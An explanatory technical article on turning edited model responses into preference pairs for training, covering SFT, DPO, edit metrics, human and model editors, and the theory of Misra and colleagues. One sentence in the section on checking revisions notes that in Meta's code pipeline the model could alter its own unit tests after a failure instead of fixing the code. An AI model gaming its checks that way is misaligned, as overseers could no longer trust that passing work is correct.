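# Edited and improved responses as preference pairs in language model training

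## Preference pairs, edits and the losses that use them

Language models can learn from corrections to their own writing. A model writes a draft answer to a prompt, and an editor, either a person or a second model, turns it into a revision, perhaps by fixing a wrong fact or cutting an unnecessary paragraph. Developers can train the model to imitate the revision, or they can pair the revision with the draft and train the model to prefer the revision.

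Developers can sometimes collect edited responses without paying annotators. Someone who asks a writing assistant for an email will often fix an unsuitable draft before sending it, and the application can log both versions. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study these logs in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They contrast them with the usual way of collecting preferences, in which a developer pays annotators to compare two responses they have no use for themselves.

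Here is a very small case. Someone asks a model which three elements are most abundant in the Earth's crust, and the model answers: "The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and iron." Oxygen and silicon are right. The third should be aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of the crust by mass, against 5 or 6 per cent for iron. An editor replaces the one word. (This is a shortened form of an example that Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) print in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*.)

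### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens it has produced so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ of $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

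Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Training code uses the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

Suppose that after "oxygen, silicon, and" the model gives "iron" a probability of 0.6 and "aluminium" 0.3. The sentence ending in "iron" is then twice as probable as the one ending in "aluminium", if we treat each word as one token and ignore the full stop. The probabilities of the first nine words don't affect this ratio because they are factors in both sentences' probabilities.

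### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to use a good answer is to make it more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by minimising a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset of prompts with target responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is the same loss developers use in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The main change is the data. Developers also mask the prompt, so the model learns to write responses rather than predict what users will ask.

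With the corrected sentence as the target, "aluminium" at probability 0.3 contributes $-\log 0.3 \approx 1.20$ to the loss, and training reduces that contribution. The loss has no term for "iron". Its probability falls only because "aluminium" gains probability and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one.

### How preferences enter

Imitation trains a model toward one reference response, but many prompts have several good ones. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives this as its reason for using preferences in open-ended writing. Preference data is also easier to collect, because people can often say which of two responses is better when they could not easily write a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) make this point to motivate their method in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

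In the standard procedure, a developer samples two responses to one prompt, and a judge picks one as the chosen response, $y_c$. The other is the rejected response, $y_r$. "Chosen" means only that the judge preferred that response to the other. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong, and that a model can still learn from the comparison.

To turn such picks into a loss, one needs a model of how judges behave. Almost everyone starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

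$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a score for the quality of a response, which nobody observes directly, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If $y_1$ scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73, and if it scores three points higher, the probability is 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change the probabilities.

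A reward model is a network that learns these scores from data. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole response. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the picks the judges actually made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ now holds prompts with a chosen and a rejected response. In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

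$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

with responses $y$ that the language model itself writes. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

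### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from a known fact about the objective above. For any reward $r$, the best possible model has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so it is the reference model with good responses scaled up and bad ones scaled down. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": dividing the right side by a constant, $Z(x)$, makes the probabilities add up to one. Let $g^*(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response, that is, $\log \pi^*(y \mid x)$ minus $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Solving for the reward gives

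$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of the best one turns $g^*$ into a log-ratio $g_\theta$ that training can change, and yields the DPO loss, again an average over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$:

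$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g_\theta(y_c) - \beta\, g_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Each log-ratio measures how much more or less probable a response has become since training began. The loss falls as the chosen response's log-ratio increases relative to the rejected response's.

In the crust example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value in *Index SLM Technical Report*, which describes a DPO stage with more than 100,000 pairs. The model and the reference are identical at the start, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.693$. Suppose training then swaps the probabilities of the two final words, so that "aluminium" has probability 0.6 and "iron" 0.3. The log-ratios become $+0.693$ and $-0.693$, the number inside $\sigma$ is about 0.139, and the loss drops to about 0.626. The nine words the sentences share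 again cancel, however training changed their probabilities, because they add the same amount to both log-ratios.

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with a weight between 0 and 1 that is largest when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it sets no target for either probability on its own.

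### An edit as a preference pair

Nothing in these formulas specifies where the two responses come from. The standard source is a choice pair: two separately sampled responses, one of which a judge picks. An edited pair starts instead from a triple $(x, y, y')$ of prompt, draft and revision, and sets $y_c = y'$ and $y_r = y$. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, write the two procedures as short equations. With $M$ for the model in training, a choice pair comes from

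$$y_1, y_2 = M(x), M(x) \qquad\quad y_c, y_r = \textit{Judge}(x, y_1, y_2)$$

and an edited pair from

$$y_r = M(x) \qquad\quad y_c = \textit{Reviser}(x, y_r)$$

The revision is written from the draft, so the two texts are not independent. No judge compares them. Instead, the developer infers that $y'$ is better than $y$ because someone changed $y$ into $y'$. If the editor leaves the draft unchanged ($y' = y$), there is no pair to learn from, although the editor may well have been content with the draft.

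Xu and colleagues also print a second response to the crust question, which makes a good choice pair with the first. It begins, "The Earth's crust is rich in elements, with oxygen, silicon, and calcium." A judge has to choose between iron and calcium, which are both wrong, and may well decide on something else, such as tone or the amount of detail. Neither opening sentence mentions aluminium, the correct element, so the label gives the model no information about it, whichever response wins.

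The two kinds of pair also differ in how close they are to the model's own writing. Data is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, this means the model at the current step. Lambert explains that in preference tuning people use the term more loosely and include text from the same model just before the preference stage began. Text from any other model is off-policy. *DCRM* (2025) sorts common preference datasets in a similar way. Some take both responses from one model, while others take them from different models or people and use a reward model or a language-model judge to label them. Sometimes the individual responses aren't judged, and the response from the model with the stronger reputation counts as chosen.

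Edited pairs don't fit neatly into this scheme because the draft is typically on-policy, while the revision combines the model's text with text from the editor that the model might never have written. Misra and colleagues stress that this differs from the usual setting, where both responses are independent samples from the reference model, and that the difference affects both the theory and the results of training.

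### Measuring an edit

A diff is a word-by-word alignment of draft and revision that marks each word as kept, added, deleted or replaced. For the crust example it is short:

| | Words 1 to 9 | Word 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft $y$ | The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and | iron |
| Revision $y'$ | The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and | aluminium |
| Diff | keep | replace |

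The usual measure of an edit's size is the Levenshtein distance (or edit distance), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Here one substitution is enough, so the word-level distance is 1.

Jaccard similarity instead measures overlap, as the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The draft and the revision share nine words, and "iron" and "aluminium" bring the total to eleven, so the similarity is $9/11 \approx 0.82$. The draft and the calcium sentence share only five words out of seventeen ($5/17 \approx 0.29$), and turning one into the other takes seven word edits.

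Edit distance depends heavily on the unit counted. Changing "iron" to "aluminium" is a distance of 1 in words but 8 in characters. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report Levenshtein distance in characters and Jaccard similarity in tokens, while Misra and colleagues compute Levenshtein distance over sub-tokens, where a long word may count as several units. Distances from different papers can therefore be compared only if the units match. Jaccard similarity ignores order, so two sentences that differ only by swapping "oxygen" and "silicon" have a similarity of 1, though their word-level edit distance is 2.

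Neither number measures quality. Replacing "aluminium" with "iron" would score exactly the same as the correction.

### What the edit seems to offer, and on what assumptions

An edited pair appears to show where a response is faulty and how to fix it, which a choice pair does not. If an edit changes only the tenth word, for example, the diff shows that word's position and the correct replacement.

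This depends first on the revision being better than the draft. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that edits improve a response and that editors make them only where they help. The improved response may still not be good, since a user in a hurry may fix only half of what is wrong. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, are more doubtful. They point out that a revision may tend to raise the reward, but the edit itself gives no estimate of how much. They add that when an editor revises a response in several steps, a half-finished version may even be worse than the draft because its style or aims are no longer consistent.

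The losses also assume Bradley-Terry behaviour, which describes a judge who could have picked either response. An editor's revision wins by construction. Misra and colleagues show one way to close this gap. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user who receives $y$ turns it into $y'$. They assume that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

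where $\pi^*$ is the best model for that user, under an objective that penalises both the editing the user has to do and distance from the reference model. If $\pi^*$ makes the aluminium sentence fifty times as probable as the iron sentence, then users must change iron to aluminium fifty times as readily as they make the opposite change. Given this, edited pairs do follow the Bradley-Terry model. The assumption leaves room for people who "correct" a right answer into a wrong one, but only at the rate the equation allows, and it seems unlikely that real users are so well calibrated.

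Reading the diff word by word also assumes that the changed words were at fault and the kept words were fine. Both assumptions fail in the longer original of the crust example. The editor replaces the draft's reasonable sentence about iron's role in forming minerals and rocks because iron is no longer in the list. The revision keeps a clause that describes silicon as a mineral group, although silicon is an element and the mineral group is the silicates.

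## Who revises the response, and under what instructions

Whether a revision improves a draft depends on who revises it and what they are trying to fix. A paid annotator and a language model with a one-line instruction will change the same draft in different ways, but the DPO loss treats either revision as the chosen response.

### Annotators who edit the better response

Meta added an editing step when it collected preferences for Llama 3, the family of open-weight models it released in 2024. Two models each responded to a prompt. An annotator chose the better response and rated how much better it was, on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta then encouraged the annotator to improve the chosen response, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback to refine it. Some prompts therefore have three responses, ranked from best to worst as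 edited, chosen and rejected.

In the crust example, an annotator might prefer the sentence that ends in "iron" to the one that ends in "calcium", and then change "iron" to "aluminium". The original iron sentence is then the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another, and the data now includes the right answer.

The annotators compared the responses before anyone edited, so here too no judge ranked the edited response above the others. Meta did run a quality analysis and human evaluation on its preference annotations as a whole.

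For the version of Llama 3 that reads images, Meta asked annotators to correct inaccuracies in the chosen response, since vision tasks leave little room for factual mistakes. It kept these edits optional because they improve quality but leave annotators less time to compare other responses. Meta also ran DPO on a small set of vision examples in which people or its best models had rewritten and verified every response. Human evaluations improved significantly, and benchmark scores did not fall as long as the set covered many tasks and training stopped early enough.

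### One person's feedback, another person's edit

Llama 3's annotators decided for themselves what to fix. For *HelpSteer3*, an NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group of annotators write feedback and another edit the responses. Three to five annotators each wrote two to ten sentences of feedback on every model response, opening with a verdict on a scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They could check facts online but could not use language models. The researchers kept the three pieces of feedback whose verdicts agreed most, because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. The editors then revised the response to follow that feedback.

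Wang and colleagues did not send editors the responses that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, because an edit could not meaningfully improve them, or those rated not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. The edits therefore come from the middle of the quality range.

Each editor also wrote a summary of the changes. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B compared the summary with each piece of feedback, and the researchers discarded any feedback that the summary didn't address. This checks the editor's account of the edit against the feedback but doesn't compare the revision with the draft.

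The resulting dataset has 14,461 drafts with their revisions, and an average of 2.3 pieces of feedback for each. The average response length changed by less than 100 characters except in coding, where it rose from about 2,240 to 3,030. Wang and colleagues think editors added comments and explanations to the code, or handled cases the draft had missed.

Early in the project, editors often ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Annotators later redid many of these tasks, which left 3,274 responses with both a bad edit and a good one. In one example, the user's whole prompt is "Tourism marriage", and the draft explains destination weddings in a list of eight points. One piece of feedback is that the point about "unique experiences" is unnecessary. The good edit only deletes that point. The bad edit deletes it too, but also drops a point about the local economy,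 adds a sentence on vendors' prices and ends with a new paragraph about marriage law.

A couple planning a wedding abroad might be glad of the extra legal advice. "Bad" here means that the edit went beyond the feedback, which isn't the same as making the response worse. Still, when the researchers looked at cases where editors disagreed with the feedback, the feedback was right much more often. Their explanation is about effort. An editor who acknowledges a serious fault has to repair it, while the person who writes the feedback doesn't. The lengths fit this account, since bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average and good edits lengthened it by 33. Deleting is less work than writing. (The 3,274 cases don't give a failure rate, because the set includes only tasks that annotators did twice.)

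Ordinary choice pairs got a more direct check. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts and responses from the same collection and had three to five people compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three closest judgments and dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart. Each of the 40,476 labels is therefore based on three people's comparisons of the two responses.

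Other projects change the guidance or the editor. CH-Wang and colleagues have annotators mark the passages they dislike, so that each revision can improve one passage. The LAMP dataset contains edits by professional writers.

### Models as editors

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a language model edit its own responses. The model, already trained to be helpful, first answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful output. In one example, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then writes a critique, following a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its response is harmful, unethical or illegal. It follows another fixed instruction to rewrite the response without the harmful content. In the revised response, the model says that hacking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and advises against it.

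The revision can serve as the draft for another round. Anthropic sampled four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing the instructions for each round at random from a set of 16 principles. It then fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the revisions from all rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful responses. The loss did not include the harmful drafts. Preference pairs were used only in the next stage, and they were choice pairs, in which the fine-tuned model wrote two responses and a model judged which was less harmful.

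The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms of its drafts, but its revisions were generally less harmful. When Anthropic skipped the critique and asked for a revision straight away, large models did about as well, though small models did worse. A model's stated reason for an edit is therefore weak evidence of what was wrong with the draft.

A model may also fail to recognise or repair its own faults, which is a reason to use a stronger editor, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues do in their method, CLAIR. Wang and colleagues show how much the editor's strength can matter. They used their human data to train one model to write feedback and another to make edits, each in an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter version. They tested these on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts on which a GPT-4 model judges the answers. Llama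 3.1 8B scored 18.3 without editing, 15.8 with feedback and edits from the smaller models, and 34.0 with feedback and edits from the larger ones.

After supervised fine-tuning alone, even the larger edit model returned the draft unchanged about 30 per cent of the time, including when the feedback named clear problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that the loss encouraged this, because human editors keep most of a draft's tokens and a model that copies the draft therefore predicts most of the target correctly. They trained a reward model to score good edits above both bad edits and unchanged copies. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying. A user who leaves a draft unchanged may have found it fine, but the model's unchanged copies were an artefact of its training.

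NVIDIA later used this kind of system to produce training data for *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). A 70-billion-parameter model wrote several drafts for each of 20,000 general prompts. One model suggested improvements, another made the edits and a third selected the best edited response, which became a target for supervised fine-tuning. These responses are a small part of the 33 million fine-tuning examples, most of which are mathematics and code.

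Some newer instructions are deliberately narrow. *StageWell* (2026), a set of Chinese dialogues that offer psychological support, includes pairs in which a model rewrote a response to improve a single named quality. The prompt tells the model to keep the response's context and core meaning, and to avoid visible changes in its other qualities. Without these limits, a rewrite might have a better tone, more specific advice and greater length, and nobody could tell which change the preference reflected. Anthropic's instruction to remove any and all harmful content doesn't limit what else the rewrite can change.

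Plenty of current preference data involves no editing. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), developers sampled four answers to each prompt, had another model score them from 1 to 10, and paired the highest with the lowest. They dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *Index SLM Technical Report* also uses scored samples for writing tasks. For unsafe requests, its developers tried human-written refusals as the chosen responses, but settled on refusals they elicited from the model itself with a system prompt.

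### Damaging a good response

A developer can also make an edited pair by damaging a good response and using the damaged version as the rejected one. In the crust example, the developer would take the correct sentence and change aluminium to iron.

For Llama 3's vision training, Meta used a text-only language model to introduce subtle but meaningful errors into conversations from the fine-tuning data, for instance by changing an object or one of its attributes, or by adding a mistake to a calculation. The edited version served as the rejected response and the original as the chosen one. For the vision reward model, Meta altered words that depended on the image, such as numbers or text visible in it. A reward model can't reliably detect such errors from the style of the answer, so it has to learn to use the image.

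The preference label is easier to trust when the rejected response is made by damaging a good one. Breaking a correct answer is usually easier than repairing a wrong one, and if the original was sound, the developer knows where the new error is. However, the model never wrote the rejected response, so training may teach it to avoid mistakes it wasn't going to make, while its usual mistakes never appear in the data. Meta also collected rejected responses that were closer to on-policy by sampling many answers from a model, keeping the best ones for fine-tuning and using the others as rejected responses.

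A preference dataset can include both improved and deliberately worsened responses. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) starts from tutors' replies to students who have made a math mistake. The researchers generated improved versions of weak replies, some better in one respect and some in several, and generated versions of good replies that were worse in controlled ways. This produced 11,346 training pairs, compared with 2,979 from ranking the existing replies.

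*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for generating training data, starts each pair with an answer intended to be good and an adversarial one. If the first answer fails a model judge's test, the toolkit requests one rewrite aimed at the quality with the lowest score. The rewrite becomes the chosen response, and the adversarial answer remains the rejected one. Because the pair leaves out the original draft, the diff between its two responses doesn't show what the editor changed.

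### Checking that the revision is better

A revision can be better in one respect and worse in another. Anthropic scored its drafts and revisions with reward models trained on human comparisons. With each revision, the harmlessness score rose and the score for helpfulness alone fell. Labeling the revision as the preferred response would therefore be right, on average, in a harmlessness dataset but wrong in a helpfulness dataset.

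Repeated editing can make an answer worse, even with a fixed criterion. In *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), one model writes feedback on an answer, revises the answer and then compares the two versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If the model picks the revision, it repeats the process on that version, for up to ten rounds. Otherwise it stops and keeps the earlier answer.

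Cayir and colleagues also ran the loop without the comparison to find out what it adds. The fifth revision then beat the second only 33 per cent of the time, so three more rounds of editing usually failed to help. With the comparison, the fifth revision won 81 per cent of the time. In an example without a judge, the answer grew wordier each round.

The judge became much less reliable in later revisions. The researchers repeated each comparison ten times, with the two answers in random order. The judge always preferred the first revision to the draft, but its agreement with its earlier decisions fell to 80 per cent within four revisions. Between the last answer it had accepted and the revision it had rejected, its choice was close to random. Pairs from early in a chain are therefore safer training data than pairs from the end. The test also measures only consistency, so a judge that always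 favoured the longer answer would pass it perfectly. *CuratorKIT* has a related weakness because the same judge identifies the fault and grades the repair, so a rewrite can pass by matching that judge's particular preferences.

Code allows a firmer test, because a computer can run it. Meta generated about a million coding dialogues in which Llama 3 attempted a problem and automated tools checked the solution for errors. When a check failed, the model received the error message and revised its work. Meta kept only the dialogues that ended with every check passed. About 20 per cent of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. The checks are still incomplete evidence of correctness, because the model wrote its own unit tests and could change them after a failure instead of fixing the code.

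For open-ended answers, Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of editing depended on the prompt. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to edit answers without feedback, then applied it to those of a strong model of the same size. The score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of fairly simple requests, rose from 57.6 to 67.4. On the harder prompts of Arena Hard, the score went from 85.0 to 84.5, a difference well within the margin of error. An otherwise identical edit model that received feedback reached 86.4, but that gain is also small compared with the uncertainty.

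Human annotators also compared the strong model's ordinary answers with those of the full editing system, which generated several drafts, edited each and selected the best. Of 44 prompts with valid answers, the edited response was better on 16, about the same on 21 and worse on 7. The sample is small, and this isn't quite a comparison of drafts with their own revisions. But if a developer had labelled all 44 edited responses as chosen, the annotators would have agreed with only 36 per cent of the labels.

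## Imitating the revision, preferring it, or reducing the editing needed

A developer can use a log of edits to train a model to write the revision, to favour the revision over the draft, or to write drafts that people leave unedited. Misra and colleagues derive an objective for each of these from the same triples of prompt, draft and revision, and work out how many triples each objective needs.

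### Three objectives from one log

Imitation is ordinary SFT with the revision as the target, so it minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$ over the logged examples. The draft doesn't appear in this loss. In the crust example, the model learns to write the aluminium sentence, and it would learn the same thing if the draft were different.

Preference learning uses both texts, with the revision as the chosen response in the DPO loss and the draft as the rejected one. This suits data from users who stop editing early, because a revision that fixes only one of three faults is a poor example to imitate but still better than the draft.

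To reduce the editing itself, the developer treats the edit distance between draft and revision, $\Delta_{\text{edit}}(y, y')$, as a cost. Two users may edit the same draft differently, so the quantity of interest is an average over the user's possible edits $q(y' \mid x, y)$:

$$c(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[\Delta_{\text{edit}}(y,y')\big]$$

The developer trains a cost model $f$ to predict the logged costs from prompts and drafts, by minimising the squared error. Reinforcement learning then looks for the language model that minimises

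$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(x,y) + \beta\, g_\theta(y)\big]$$

averaged over prompts, where $g_\theta(y)$ is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss. Its average over the model's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so this is the usual reinforcement learning objective with the negative cost as the reward. A cost model can be badly wrong about responses unlike any in the log, so Misra and colleagues analyse a pessimistic version. Among all the cost models that fit the log about equally well, it takes the highest predicted cost for each response. That is impractical to compute for a language model, and they use it only in the proofs.

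The objective of reducing editing uses the revision only to measure how much editing was needed. Changing "iron" to "aluminium" is recorded only as a one-word edit, and the language model has to try other sentences to find out which word would have needed no editing.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) introduced the aim of reducing users' editing over a series of requests in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. They changed the prompts rather than the model's parameters. After each substantial edit, GPT-4 wrote a short description of the preference behind it, such as "bullet points", and later prompts included the descriptions from similar past requests. Compared with no learning, this reduced a simulated user's editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails.

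### When the user changes nothing

Misra and colleagues call an unchanged draft an empty edit and record it as a triple with $y' = y$ and a cost of zero. In SFT, training on this draft makes the model more likely to write it again, and a cost model can be trained to predict a cost of zero for it. But in the DPO loss the two log-ratios are equal, so the loss stays at 0.693 whatever probability the model assigns to the draft. A developer who uses only preference learning therefore gets no training signal from the drafts that users accepted.

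A draft accepted without edits isn't always good. *PEGRL* (2026) trains a language model to translate a text and then correct its translation. The reward is zero if the model leaves the translation unchanged and the translation's estimated quality is below 0.95.

Gao and colleagues found that when a user made no edits, GPT-4 would conclude that the user had no preference, although the draft may have needed no changes because it already followed the preference. Their method therefore doesn't ask GPT-4 to explain very small or empty edits, and instead stores the preference description it had used to write the draft.

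### From edits to the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model needs randomness, which edited pairs seem to lack because a revision is always preferred to its draft. Misra and colleagues treat which of the two texts was the draft as the random element.

Take two possible answers to one prompt, $a$ and $b$. They can enter the log together in two ways. The model may write $a$ and the user may change it to $b$, which has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,q(b \mid a)$ if we leave the prompt out of the notation. Or the model may write $b$ and the user may change it to $a$, with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,q(a \mid b)$. Given that the log contains this pair, the probability that $b$ is the revision is

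$$p(b \succ a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,q(b \mid a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,q(b \mid a) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,q(a \mid b)}$$

The next step needs the assumption about users described earlier, which Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(b \mid a)}{q(a \mid b)} = \frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

It allows us to replace $q(b \mid a)$ with $q(a \mid b)\,\pi^*(b)/\pi^*(a)$. The factor $q(a \mid b)$ then appears in every term and cancels:

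$$p(b \succ a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\pi^*(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\pi^*(b) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,\pi^*(a)}$$

The best model $\pi^*$ minimises the expected cost plus the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so it has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-c(y)/\beta}$. Substituting this puts $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)$ into every term, and it cancels too:

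$$p(b \succ a) = \frac{e^{-c(b)/\beta}}{e^{-c(b)/\beta} + e^{-c(a)/\beta}} = \sigma\left(\frac{c(a) - c(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward $-c(y)/\beta$. The derivation never assumes that the two texts are independent samples.

In the crust example, the model writes "iron" twice as often as "aluminium" (0.6 against 0.3). If users change iron to aluminium fifty times as readily as they make the opposite change, the log will contain a hundred corrections for every change in the wrong direction, so $p(b \succ a)$ is about 0.99.

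### What the balance equation asks of users

The equation holds only if users sometimes reverse each kind of edit they make. Misra and colleagues give a small artificial example that satisfies it, in which a user chooses among $N$ fixed responses. Whatever the draft, the user picks the best response with some extra probability and otherwise picks one of the $N$ at random. With ten responses and an extra probability of 0.5, a user who receives the best response keeps it 55 per cent of the time and replaces it with a worse one 45 per cent of the time. Someone who knows that aluminium is right would never replace it with a wrong answer, which makes the ratio on the left of the equation infinite.

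Also, no $\pi^*$ can reproduce editing tendencies that form a cycle. For example, people might tend to make a blunt email more polite, a polite one shorter, and a short one blunter, which returns it to the original. $\pi^*$ would have to rank each version above the one before, and so rank the original above itself.

Because $\pi^*$ depends on the reference model, the equation ties a user's habits to the model that wrote the drafts, and a user who satisfies it with one model will generally violate it with another. The Bradley-Terry result does not require $\pi^*$, however. If the ratio of edits matches the ratio under any fixed distribution $\mu$, the same algebra gives a Bradley-Terry model with reward $\log \mu(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Preference learning would still make sense, but the reward would no longer measure how much editing a response needs.

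Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, make do with a weaker assumption. If $R$ is the user's hidden reward and $y^*$ the best possible response, they require only that

$$R(y') - R(y) \ge \alpha\,\big(R(y^*) - R(y)\big) - \xi$$

An edit with $\alpha = 0.2$ closes at least a fifth of the gap between the draft and the best response, and $\xi$ allows for edits that fall short of this or make the draft worse. The framework extends Shivaswamy and Joachims's work on linear models in *Coactive Learning*. For a system that always gives its highest-scoring response, Tucker and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best response is at most $1/\alpha$ times the sum of the average edit error $\xi$ and the preference learner's average loss. Small improvements are therefore enough, but they loosen the bound.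 The bound is useful only if the preference learner does well over time, which they can't guarantee for a large network. They also train with DPO, so their practical method still uses the Bradley-Terry model.

They tested it on a summariser with 7 billion parameters and an assistant with 13 billion, using a stronger model to simulate the user. In the main setting, the stronger model wrote five new responses, and the simulation returned the worst one that was still better than the draft. GPT-4 preferred the trained summariser's output to the original model's 67 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a summariser trained on choice pairs. This isn't good evidence for editing itself, since the revisions were fresh answers from a better model. A closer imitation of editing, in which the stronger model rewrote only the last five or ten tokens of a summary, also raised the reward during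 training. The method tolerated wrong labels well. When the simulation could return responses worse than the draft, more than 35 per cent of the summariser's labels were wrong late in training, but its win rate stayed at 67 per cent.

### How far one round of edits can take the model

The balance equation also lets Misra and colleagues calculate how close the edited texts as a whole are to what the user wants. They measure closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. Let $q \circ \pi$ be the distribution of texts after users have edited drafts from a model $\pi$. Their contraction lemma is

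$$\big\| q \circ \pi - \pi^* \big\|_{\text{TV}} \le (1 - \gamma)\,\big\| \pi - \pi^* \big\|_{\text{TV}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest probability, over all possible drafts, that a user turns the draft into the single best response in one edit.

The proof starts with drafts from $\pi^*$. By the balance equation, $\pi^*(a)\,q(b \mid a) = \pi^*(b)\,q(a \mid b)$, users edit $a$ into $b$ as often as $b$ into $a$, so editing doesn't change the distribution. The proof then compares these drafts with drafts from $\pi$. Users turn at least a share $\gamma$ of each group into the same best response, and that share no longer contributes to the difference between the groups. Editing the rest can't increase that difference.

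If the distance starts at 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.2, one round of edits reduces it to at most 0.4. If a model then imitated those edited texts perfectly and users edited its new drafts, the distance would fall to at most 0.32. Misra and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on alternating these two steps approaches $\pi^*$ over time, though it needs new edits in every round.

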